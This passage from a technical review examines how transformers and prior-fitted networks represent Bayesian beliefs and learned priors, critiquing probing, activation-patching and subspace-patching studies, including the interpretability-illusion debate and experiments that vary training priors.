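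In a network trained with x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a symbol's influence falls to 9% after four more steps. The learned attention weights followed this decay and hardly depended on which symbols were present. The vectors that attention summed pointed towards the corners of the triangle.

Separate corrections do not give exact beliefs. With the settings of Shai and colleagues, the formula gives a probability of 1.29 for two As, but the correct value is 0.975. As expected from this error, the residual stream after attention showed a different fractal from the exact one, and the feed-forward layer then corrected its shape.

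This decay is better evidence about the prior than a successful belief probe. It is nearly the same for every context, so the weights must determine it. An experimenter who knew only that the training process belonged to the Mess3 family could estimate x from the decay.

### Entropy in the wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) measured uncertainty rather than beliefs. Their tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", have an exact posterior and far too many possible explanations to memorise. In one, each sequence has its own random one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs, and the network must predict the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally probable, so after k pairs the entropy is log₂(20 − k) bits. The entropy of a 2.7-million-parameter transformer's predictions matched this value to within 0.003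 bits on average.

The researchers then projected the network's attention outputs onto their main directions of variation. The points lay along a smooth curve, ordered by posterior entropy. After 100,000 training steps the low-entropy points were still bunched together. By 150,000 steps they had spread out along the curve, and predictions for the corresponding contexts had improved. (The figure's caption leaves open whether each point is the output of one attention head or of a whole layer.)

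The curve does not show that the network represents entropy, because a direction that counted pairs or tracked position in the sequence would produce the same curve. Inputs never repeat in this task, so the entropy depends only on how many pairs came before. A prior that favoured some mappings over others would distinguish these possibilities, because contexts with equal numbers of pairs would then have different entropies.

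In the hidden Markov task of Agarwal and colleagues, which has five states and new transition and emission probabilities for each sequence, entropy varies between contexts of equal length. The average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 and 0.029 bits at length 50. But each sequence has a header that gives the network the transition and emission probabilities, whereas the network of Shai and colleagues had to learn its task's probabilities in training. The weights therefore need a procedure for updating beliefs but hardly any prior. A regression task had a more substantial prior, but there Agarwal and colleagues compared only the predictions with the exact answer.

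Probes for entropy and probes for beliefs can also give different results. In the triangle, entropy is highest at the centre and falls towards every corner, so it is not a linear function of position. Agarwal and colleagues found an example in Mamba, an architecture without attention. On the hidden Markov task, its entropy error was 0.024 bits, about half that of a transformer of similar size. A linear probe for entropy on its last layer had an R² of only 0.40, yet the activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

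### Choosing between two kinds of rule

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) added a second level to the prior, much like the choice of lengthscale in the fair-coin example. The program tosses a fair coin to choose between two classes of mappings on 16 numbers. One class contains every one-to-one mapping, and the other contains only the 16 rotations, which add the same constant to each number and wrap round at 16. If the pairs seen so far fit a rotation, the posterior probability of the rotation class grows quickly. The last column shows what that probability would be if the program chose rotations only one time in ten.

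| Pairs seen | Evidence ratio for rotations | Posterior, prior 0.5 | Posterior, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 | 0.997 |

Any single pair fits some rotation, so after one pair the posterior still equals the prior. The network's own prior can therefore be calculated from the probability it gives to the label that the rotation predicts for a second input. That probability should be 0.53 if the prior is 0.5, and 0.16 if the prior is 0.1. Few tasks reveal a learned prior so directly, and by the fourth pair the two priors lead to almost the same prediction. Dalal and colleagues calculated the network's class probabilities from its output in this way at every position, and these differed from the exact ones by 0.04 on average. This method measures the network's predictions and does not locate the class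 probability in its activations.

The network failed when the program relabelled the numbers at random in each sequence and supplied the new order in a header. The average error in the class probability rose to 0.92, so the network predicted almost as if rotations did not exist, although the program still chose them half the time. Enlarging the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters barely reduced the entropy error. The network succeeded when the program used the same relabelling for every sequence.

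Relabelling also did no harm when the special class consisted of mappings that swap numbers in pairs, which a network can recognise without arithmetic. The failure on rotations therefore came from calculating the evidence, as it did with the original PFN's coin flips, and not from the prior over classes. Inferring the learned prior from the predictions alone would have given a value near zero.

### Counting evidence for a hidden cause

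*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies tiny networks in which one can follow a belief almost from input to output. The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stands for a cause and two for its effects, and each can be plus or minus. The cause is plus half the time, and each effect matches it with probability p. There are three sets of symbols, each with a different p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

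For p = 0.8, one plus effect makes the odds of a plus cause 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Two plus effects make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and two effects that disagree cancel. Bayesian updating is addition in log-odds, so two plus effects provide twice the evidence of one.

The attention layer, however, roughly averages the two symbols instead of adding them, so a second identical piece of evidence has no further effect. Just after attention, the activation along the direction that tracks the cause takes only three values, for plus, minus and cancelled evidence. Posteriors of 0.80 and 0.94 get the same value. A linear probe fitted separately at each length would appear to find the exact posterior here, but a single probe used at both lengths would reveal the error.

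Most of the counting happens in the final layer normalisation, a standard step that divides the residual stream by its own spread. The residual stream also contains a vector for each variable seen so far (the cause, the first effect or the second effect), and these three vectors sum to zero. The average of any two is therefore minus half the third, so this part of the residual stream shrinks when a second symbol arrives. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the belief.

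For one symbol set, the networks were never trained to predict the cause after both effects. Their answers for that set were still sensible, but the shrinkage was only 67% of its usual size and the log-odds less than doubled.

To check that the networks use this direction, Mohammadpour and Franke shifted activations along it after the first effect. The predictions for the cause and the remaining effect moved together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. With p = 0.8, for example, raising the probability of a plus cause to 0.8 should raise the probability of a plus effect to 0.68.

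The study compares two context lengths, but the prior on the cause is 50:50, which adds zero to the log-odds. If the cause were plus 80% of the time, the network would have to add 1.39 to the log-odds in every context, and an experimenter could look for that constant. The strength p is also fixed across sequences, and it affects the networks' symbol embeddings, which are weights. The embeddings of the plus and minus versions of an effect lie further apart when p is larger. As with the attention decay in Mess3, an experimenter can see this constant of the training program without probing for a belief.

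### Language models, where nobody wrote the prior down

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra looked for the entropy curve from their wind-tunnel experiments in language models with up to 14 billion parameters and in two larger mixture-of-experts models. Ordinary text has no exact posterior, so they compared the last layer's value vectors with the entropy of each model's next-word prediction. On mixed text, the absolute rank correlation between that entropy and the vectors' position along their main direction of variation was 0.32 for Pythia-410M, 0.34 for Phi-2 and 0.59 for Llama-3.2-1B. On mathematical text alone, where the researchers expected a cleaner curve, the correlations fell to 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51.

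The top two directions' share of the variance rose from 51% to 74% for Llama on mathematical text, but it hardly changed for the other two models. The figures for Pythia-410M are also inconsistent. Its first direction's share of the variance on mixed text is given as 79.6% in one place and 12–25% in another.

The test is much weaker if it uses the model's own entropy instead of the exact posterior. The last layer feeds the output, so the two are likely to be related even when the output is wrong. A model that doubled every log-odds, giving a probability of 0.94 where the evidence supports 0.80, could pass just as easily.

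Agarwal and colleagues made an exact answer computable again by giving the models prompts with up to eight words labelled positive or negative. They assumed that each prompt has a hidden rate θ of positive words, with a uniform prior, and that 10% of labels are wrong. The main direction correlated with the entropy computed from these assumptions at about 0.65 to 0.80 in four of five models, but showed no correlation in the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Exact entropy falls as examples are added, so a direction that only tracked the number of examples would also correlate with it.

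One control was meant to exclude such explanations. The researchers shuffled the labels among the words, which largely stopped the movement along the main direction. They took this as support, reasoning that shuffling should destroy the evidence. But under their stated likelihood, the posterior depends only on the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling leaves unchanged, so the exact belief should have moved as before. The models were apparently responding to the match between words and labels, which does not affect this posterior.

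The researchers also removed the main direction from the value vectors at five layers of Pythia-410M. Its correlation with entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, while the agreement between the model's predictions and the assumed posterior changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not perform it.

Even a comparison of predictions depends on the choice of prior. Under the uniform prior, one positive label gives the next label a 0.61 probability of being positive, an entropy of 0.97 bits. If a model instead assumed that the words in a prompt are either all positive or all negative, with equal probability, the same label would give a probability of 0.82 and an entropy of 0.68 bits. The difference of 0.29 bits is within the range of the four better models' average errors, 0.23 to 0.44 bits. An error of that size could therefore come from poor updating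 or from correct updating of a different prior. In the controlled tasks, the program that generates the training data determines the right prior, but no such program generated the text a language model learned from.

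## Interventions that test whether the network uses what was found

A probe may recover a frequency from activations even if the rest of the network does not use it. Activation patching tests for this by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the prediction. The experimenter runs the network on two contexts, A and B, and stores the activations from B. The experimenter then reruns it on A, replacing a chosen activation with the corresponding one from B, and lets the remaining layers compute the prediction. If the prediction moves towards the one for B, the network uses something in that activation that differs between the two contexts.

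Sharma and colleagues score each patch by its causal effect:

causal effect = 1 − MSE(patched, B) / MSE(A, B)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions at the same query points, and A and B are the network's normal predictions from each context. Suppose the predictions at two query points are 0.2 and 0.4 from context A, and 1.0 and −0.4 from context B. MSE(A, B) is then 0.64. If a patch changes A's predictions to 0.6 and 0.0, their MSE from B falls to 0.16. The causal effect is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75, although the predictions have moved only halfway to B's. Because the errors are squared, an effect of 0.59 corresponds to about 36% of the distance.

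The two runs in a patching experiment use the same weights, so a patch can show how the network uses a property of the context but not where it stores its prior.

### Replacing the whole latent

In the decoupled-value network, Sharma and colleagues separately patched the latent at the query positions, the values (which encode the context labels) and the keys (which encode the context inputs). They used 50 pairs of sinusoids whose frequencies differed by at least 1 Hz.

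| What the patch replaces | Causal effect at layer 1 | Causal effect at layers 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent entering the layer | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Values | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keys | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Most of these results follow from the network's design. Both signals use the same inputs, so their keys are identical. The latents entering the first layer are also identical, because they encode only the query inputs. Replacing the values amounts to giving the network the donor's data. The results are reported layer by layer, but the value patch must have covered all six layers at once. If replacing the values in the sixth layer alone were enough to produce B's prediction, inserting B's latent there could not also produce it while that layer still used A's values.

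The 0.999 for the latent from layer 2 onwards is the informative result. After a patch at layer 2, five layers still have access to A's labels through the values, yet the prediction follows B almost perfectly. The first layer must therefore already collect nearly everything the network needs from the context. Three pairs of random functions, with lengthscales of 0.05 and 2, gave the same pattern.

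Sharma and colleagues conclude that the latent causally carries the frequency. But a full patch transfers everything the latent contains about the donor, including its phase and perhaps the finished prediction at each query point. These signals are densely sampled, so a network could predict most labels well from their neighbours without estimating the frequency.

The causal effect is also a poor measure of whether a patch has changed frequency in particular. A hypothetical patch could give A's prediction B's frequency but leave A's phase unchanged. Over whole cycles, the MSE between two sinusoids of amplitude 1 is 1 if their frequencies differ, and 1 − cos δ if they differ only in phase, by δ. The causal effect of this patch would therefore be cos δ, which averages to zero if the phases are independent. A score of 0.999 on such pairs would require the patch to change the phase too. A better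 test would give A and B the same phase, or measure the frequency of the patched prediction instead of its distance from B's prediction.

### Patching a few directions

Subspace patching replaces only some directions of the latent. To choose the directions, Sharma and colleagues ran the decoupled network on 2,500 sinusoids (500 frequencies with five phases each) and computed the principal components of the pooled latents at the second layer. They ranked the 128 components by how strongly they correlated with frequency, then patched the k highest-ranked components, the k lowest-ranked, or k random directions.

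| Directions patched (k) | Highest correlation with frequency | Lowest correlation | Random | k/128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.676 | 0.023 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.689 | 0.115 | 0.149 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 0.977 | 0.135 | 0.326 | 0.250 |

The conference abstract by Sharma and colleagues describes the frequency-ranked directions as an order of magnitude more effective than random directions. This is right for two to eight directions in this network, but with 32 directions the factor is 3. The researchers found the same ordering in TabPFN 2.5 and in the PFN with original attention.

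The detailed results fit less well with the idea that frequency explains the effect. The component most correlated with frequency has almost no effect by itself, but adding the second raises the effect to 0.592. The next 14 components add little, and those ranked 17th to 32nd add most of the remaining effect. Correlation with frequency is evidently a poor guide to how much each component matters. If the phases were independent, the phase calculation could explain why the first component is weak, since a direction that carried only frequency would score about zero. But then the second component must carry something besides frequency.

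The patched directions might carry the prediction itself. Patching all 128 directions gives 0.999, which implies that the procedure replaces the coordinates at every query position, not just their average. One number per position is enough to hold the predicted mean of a whole curve, so a PFN's latent should contain a few directions with a large effect on the prediction, whether or not the network represents frequency.

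### Whether variance explains the advantage

The top-ranked directions could also beat random ones because they hold more of the latent's variance. Suppose the later layers respond equally to all directions, so that squared distances between predictions are proportional to squared distances between latents. The causal effect is then the patched directions' share of the squared difference between the two latents. For k random directions out of 128, this share averages k/128. The last two columns of the table agree closely up to k = 8, and the random directions do slightly better after that. So the random baseline mostly measures how much of the latent the patch replaced.

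In TabPFN, the first principal component accounts for 73.6% of the variance of the pooled latents for random functions with a squared exponential kernel. Under the same assumption, patching it would have an effect of about 0.74, compared with 0.005 for one random direction, even if the later layers gave it no special role. Matching its variance would take about 141 of the 192 directions, chosen at random. Sharma and colleagues report that patching random directions changed predictions appreciably only when they patched more than 100, which is roughly what we would expect if variance explained the effect.

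None of their baselines matches the variance of the top-ranked directions. A better control would be a set of directions with the same total variance but little correlation with frequency. Another option is to divide each effect by the variance of the patched subspace. Huang and Hahn (2025) did this for the language model GPT-2 Small in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They divided the residual stream into subspaces without using labels, then tested whether the effect of changing one piece of information was concentrated in a single subspace. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is higher when the effects are less equal. Dividing by variance hardly changed the score in one of their five tests (0.89 before and 0.90 after), but in another it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.38, so that their partition ranked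 below rather than above one based on principal components.

The results on random functions raise another doubt about what the patched subspace represents. In the decoupled network, where no component's correlation with the lengthscale exceeded 0.30, patching the 64 highest-ranked components gave a causal effect of 0.93. The squared correlations add up to at most 1, so the root-mean-square correlation over 64 components is at most 0.125. Sharma and colleagues call this half of the latent the "spectral subspace", but most of its directions have almost no linear relation to the lengthscale.

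### Real datasets and a permuted target

Real datasets have no known frequency by which to rank directions, so Sharma and colleagues ranked them by variance alone. They ran TabPFN 2.5 on eight pairs of datasets with 5 to 499 features, including red and white wine, two batches of gas-sensor readings, and two groups of speakers from ISOLET, a collection of spoken letters. Each context had 100 rows, and the network made predictions for the same 30 test rows from both contexts. The researchers patched either the middle block (12 of 24) or the last.

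For this experiment they used plain distances instead of squared ones, so moving halfway scores 0.5. They also divided each effect by that of replacing the whole block output, which was only 0.58 to 0.94 because the software converts TabPFN's output back to the label scale of context A. These are the results for six of the pairs at block 12, including a control:

| Pair | Features | Top 32 directions | Top 64 directions | 64 random directions |
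|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers and milk production | 5 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Building energy, heating and cooling load | 8 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Building energy, heating load and the same labels permuted | 8 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Red and white wine | 11 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Gas sensors, two batches | 127 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| ISOLET, two groups of speakers | 499 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

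In every real pair except ISOLET, the top 64 of 192 directions carried 85 to 95% of the achievable effect. The 64 directions with the least variance carried at most 2%. The number of directions needed for half the effect rose only from 24 to 64 as the number of features grew a hundredfold.

In the control, the researchers shuffled the donor's labels among its rows, which destroyed any relation between inputs and labels. The effect was just as concentrated as in the other pairs, and 16 directions were enough to produce half of it, fewer than in any real pair. The concentration therefore doesn't depend on the donor context having a frequency, a lengthscale or any other pattern for the network to infer. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues claim only to have located the channel through which the context acts. Their experiment provides no evidence about what that channel carries on real data.

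The selected directions also hold more variance than random ones because they were ranked by variance, but Sharma and colleagues do not report how much. If all directions mattered equally and each one's share of the difference between contexts matched its share of the variance, the top 64 would have to hold about 98% of the variance to produce an effect of 0.85, and 99.8% to produce 0.95. Such shares are possible, but the gas-sensor pair doesn't fit this explanation. Its first 32 directions would have to hold 33% of the variance and the next 32 would have to hold 65%, which is impossible when directions are ranked in decreasing order of variance. For that pair at least, some directions matter more than their variance suggests, possibly because much of the variance is between rows and features of the same dataset, while a patch depends on differences between the two contexts.

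### The subspace illusion

A subspace patch can also succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using a network small enough to calculate by hand. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first hidden unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

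Suppose we patch from a donor with x = 5 into a receiver with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The donor's hidden state, (5, 0, 5), lies further along this direction than the receiver's, (1, 0, 1), only because the disconnected unit differs. Adding the difference along this direction, (2, 2, 0), to the receiver's state gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's, so the causal effect is 1 even though the patch never touched the unit that normally carries the signal. The patch used the difference in the disconnected unit to change the dormant unit, which changed the output.

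Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences containing two names, one of them repeated, with the name that had appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The direction was meant to carry the order in which the two names first appear. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed.

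| What the patch replaces | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feed-forward layer | −8% |
| Trained direction in those hidden units | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole feed-forward layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet one direction within the layer seemed to control the answer. Most of that control disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. They could also find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect on the answer when they removed the part that does not affect the three attention heads that mainly read the name order.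 They recommend patching the residual stream, which every signal at a given position has to pass through, and confirming the result by other means.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may have a disconnected part too. As an example, they apply the test to the third hidden unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

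The example depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching along it, which makes the output 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes when its remaining part is rescaled, because that part lies on the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader complaint. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the faithful one.

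The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Patching along the trained direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components usually share a task, so shifting the model's preference by nearly half is substantial for a single component. The groups disagree less than this suggests, because Wu and colleagues repeated the search and, like Makelov and colleagues, found a direction that worked well in the residual stream and almost nothing in the feed-forward layer.

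### What choosing directions by variance prevents

Sharma and colleagues argue that their real-data test guards against the illusion because they chose the directions without using labels. They also patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. The small network shows why choosing directions by variance helps. Its hidden states vary only along (1, 0, 1)/√2, so this is the only principal component with any variance. Patching along it replaces the whole hidden state and produces 5 by the normal route. A fully dormant direction has no variance, so every component with variance is perpendicular to it. The mixture of disconnected and dormant units is not perpendicular to the dormant direction, so it cannot be one of the leading components.

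Principal components can still be combined in unnatural ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. If the points fill the disc evenly, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so principal component analysis doesn't prevent this. In a PFN, a patch might combine the donor's frequency with coordinates that describe a curve of a different frequency, a combination that no real context would produce. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

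In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to measure how often patches exploit them. The pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the benchmark. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of the successful patches from distributed alignment search worked mainly through pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When the researchers took directions trained before the planting and applied them at up to four times their normal strength, between 31 and 77% of the successes still depended mainly on the planted pathways. A patch can therefore trigger a pathway by accident, although training the direction to exploit one makes the problem worse.

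The results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. When planted pathways pushed neurons outside that range, the check caught 80 to 94% of the wrong successes, but it caught at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Liu and Chen did not test principal components or PFNs. Unnatural combinations are the main remaining risk for the patches of Sharma and colleagues.

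### Predictions about depth and width

Sharma and colleagues used the patching results to make two predictions about the design of PFNs. Since the first layer already collects the information, adding layers beyond the second should bring diminishing returns. And since a few directions account for most of the effect, a narrow latent should be enough, although they acknowledge that learning might require more width. They trained decoupled-value networks with six widths, three depths and two kinds of attention, using three random seeds per combination, for 108 runs in all. The table gives the mean squared error on test functions, in units of 10⁻⁵, for multi-query attention, in which the heads share keys and values.

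| Width of the latent | Error with 2 layers | Error with 6 layers | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,090 | 106 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 62.6 | 20.4 | 3.1 |
| 48 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 96 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 128 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The gain from extra width levels off at a width of about 48 to 64, well below the patched network's width of 128. A two-layer network of width 64 has about 105,000 parameters, a twelfth as many as the largest network in the sweep, and its error is about 2.5 times as large.

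The results gave less support to the prediction about depth. Sharma and colleagues write that the gain from depth shrinks as the latent gets narrower, which they take as a sign that later layers mainly format the network's prediction. Their description fits the results from width 128 down to 48, but not the two narrowest networks, which gained most from depth. Some of this may be noise, since at width 16 the spread between seeds was larger than the average error.

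The sweep also omits the most direct test, a network with one layer, which should predict fairly well if the first layer collects nearly everything the network needs. The shallowest networks in the sweep have two layers. Diminishing returns from depth are common on easy tasks, and the same results could occur if the first layer collected nearby labels instead of a frequency. Every run used the same spectral-mixture prior, so the sweep cannot show whether a different prior would require a different depth or width.

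## Changing the training prior and looking again

Probing and patching usually compare different contexts within one network, whose prior stays fixed. To study the prior, an experimenter has to give the same context to two networks with different training priors. If their predictions differ, as they do for the fair and biased coins (0.86 and 0.50), the difference must come from the weights, because the context is the same.

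The comparison works only if the two networks match in everything except their training prior. Architecture and training budget also shape predictions, and two networks with the same prior but different random starting weights will arrange their activations differently. For one-layer linear attention, the formula for the trained weight isolates the effect of the prior. Several groups have changed the training prior of larger networks, but mostly for other purposes, and few then examined the networks' internals.

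### Frequency in networks trained on decision trees

Sharma and colleagues changed the prior to test whether a network needs smooth or periodic training functions to represent frequency. They trained nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN's architecture, only on functions defined by decision trees. A decision tree splits rows by thresholds on single features and gives every row in the same final group, or leaf, the same output. These functions are therefore flat with sudden jumps. For regression, the trees had two to four levels of splits, so at most 16 leaves, and each network trained on about 320,000 datasets.

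The researchers fitted a linear probe to 500 sinusoids and tested it on another 500. Across five three-block networks, the probe recovered frequency with an average R² of 0.951, compared with 0.089 before training. Networks with six blocks reached 0.989. The researchers then patched the last block's latent between pairs of sinusoids, again ranking directions by their correlation with frequency.

| Directions patched | Three blocks, top-ranked | Three blocks, random | Six blocks, top-ranked | Six blocks, random |
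|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The latent has 96 directions in the smaller networks and 192 in the larger ones. Patching the top 16 of 192 had an effect of 0.68, about eleven times the effect of patching 16 random directions, although the standard deviation across the five networks was 0.23. The direction most correlated with frequency had little effect by itself, as in the decoupled-value network. The patched directions may again represent the final prediction instead of a frequency, especially in the last block, because the prediction head reads that block's output directly.

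Sharma and colleagues conclude that a network can represent and use frequency without a spectral training prior. They argue that any network that learns regression in context has to infer how fast the target varies, because this determines how far it can rely on neighbouring examples.

A simple model of step functions supports this explanation. Suppose a function of one input jumps at random, λ times per unit on average, and takes an independent value after each jump. Two points at distance τ share a value only if no jump falls between them, which has probability exp(−λτ). The covariance is therefore proportional to

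k(τ) = exp(−λ|τ|)

This is a valid stationary kernel, and half of its variance lies at frequencies below λ/2π. That is about 0.5 cycles per unit when λ = 3 jumps per unit, and 2.4 when λ = 15. The tree prior has no explicit frequency parameter, but its functions differ in how fast they vary, so a network that infers the jump rate has inferred something closely related to frequency.

The explanation does not apply to every regression prior. A network trained on a Gaussian process with one fixed kernel and known noise has no rate to infer, because the weights that the exact prediction gives the labels depend only on the inputs. The fixed-lengthscale PFN of Müller, Hollmann and colleagues would make a good control. If a linear probe recovered frequency from it just as well, the need to infer a rate could not be the reason the probe succeeds.

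The six-block networks trained on trees scored slightly higher on the frequency probe than the PFN with original attention, which had trained on spectral mixtures. Finding frequency in an unfamiliar network is therefore no evidence that its prior was spectral.

### Memorised and general priors

A second line of work varies how many explanations the prior contains. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M slope vectors from a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions and used only those vectors to generate training data. Each context had up to 16 examples, with noise variance σ² = 0.25.

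The exact estimator for this training prior is a weighted average of the M vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Each weight pᵢ is the posterior probability of one vector. If the program instead drew a new vector from the normal distribution every time, the exact estimator would be ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The finite-list estimator and ridge regression can disagree strongly. In one dimension, suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the context is a single example with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The finite-list estimator gives a slope of 0.96, while ridge regression gives 0.40. More data can widen the gap, because the finite-list estimator assigns zero probability to any slope outside the list. After a hundred examples from a true slope of 0.5, ridge regression gives 0.50 and the finite-list estimator gives 1.

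With up to about 64 vectors in the list, the trained transformer performed like the finite-list estimator and did poorly on new slopes. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Training on more data from the same list brought the predictions closer to the finite-list estimator below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though the finite-list estimator has a lower training loss.

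Above the threshold, the learned prior departs from the training prior, as it did in the regression networks of Aswadi and colleagues. Networks trained on 32,768 slope vectors predict almost the same values as networks trained on an unlimited supply. Raventós and colleagues replaced each vector in the exact estimator with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new slopes. The transformer still did better, so a blurred memory of the list does not explain the similarity.

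Limited storage is a more plausible cause, but it does not fit all the results. The main network had roughly 1.6 million weights in its layers. A smaller one, with about 200,000, had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 vectors. Both thresholds work out to between 6 and 12 weights per number in the list. But widening the main network did not raise its threshold, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it.

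Raventós and colleagues compared the weights of networks with different priors, though they did not study activations. Networks trained on very long lists of slope vectors lay in the same low-loss region of weight space as a network trained on unlimited slopes. A large barrier of high loss separated that network from those trained on fewer than 8,192 vectors. A memorised prior and a general one therefore seem to be different solutions, rather than one solution with a few constants changed.

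### When the switch happens, and what changes inside

The same switch appears in other tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for linear regression and for drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) adds that the spread of the tasks matters as well as their number. In 480 networks, the researchers varied both the number of regression tasks and the angle over which the tasks were spread. Networks trained on a narrow spread generalised poorly to tasks outside it. The transition to better generalisation came at an angle of about 120°, and changing the depth or the number of input dimensions did not move it. The networks extended their learned prior to directions that the training prior excluded only after training on a wide range of other directions. Both papers base these comparisons on the networks'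 predictions.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the internal circuits of transformers trained on sequences from K Markov chains with ten states each. In a Markov chain, the next state is random and depends only on the current one. A network can identify which of the K chains produced a sequence and use the transition probabilities it has stored for that chain, or it can count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. To trace the circuits in a two-layer transformer, the researchers replaced the vector passing along one connection with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed.

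In the general solution, the first attention layer looks up the previous state at each position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves what followed them. In the memorising solution, the first layer does the same, but the second combines information from across the sequence into a vector that represents the chain. Later weights decode this vector into a prediction. The vector depends on the context, while the memorised chains must be stored in the weights that encode and decode it. Changing the training prior changed how the network predicts, and the researchers could see the difference in its attention patterns.

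The general solution can also have a prior, though it is less visible. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely in advance, the exact prediction adds one imaginary observation of each of the ten states to the counts. If the current state has occurred twice before and the same state followed it both times, the probability of that state coming next is 3/12, rather than the 1 that the raw counts would give. To find the learned prior in this circuit, researchers would have to find whatever produces those extra counts.

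Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in K, the number of chains. Above the first threshold, the general circuit takes the same time to form whatever the value of K. Below it, the memorising circuit forms first. Between the thresholds, the general circuit forms first and the memorising one later replaces it. The delay before this replacement grows roughly with the inverse square of K's distance from the second threshold, so halving that distance makes the delay about four times as long. Above the second threshold the network stays general, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to a limit on how many chains it can reliably encode and retrieve.

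The learned prior therefore depends on the length of training as well as on the program, so two checkpoints from the same run can have different learned priors even though the training prior never changed. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar sequence in regression, where networks below the threshold first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

### Tabular models with different synthetic priors

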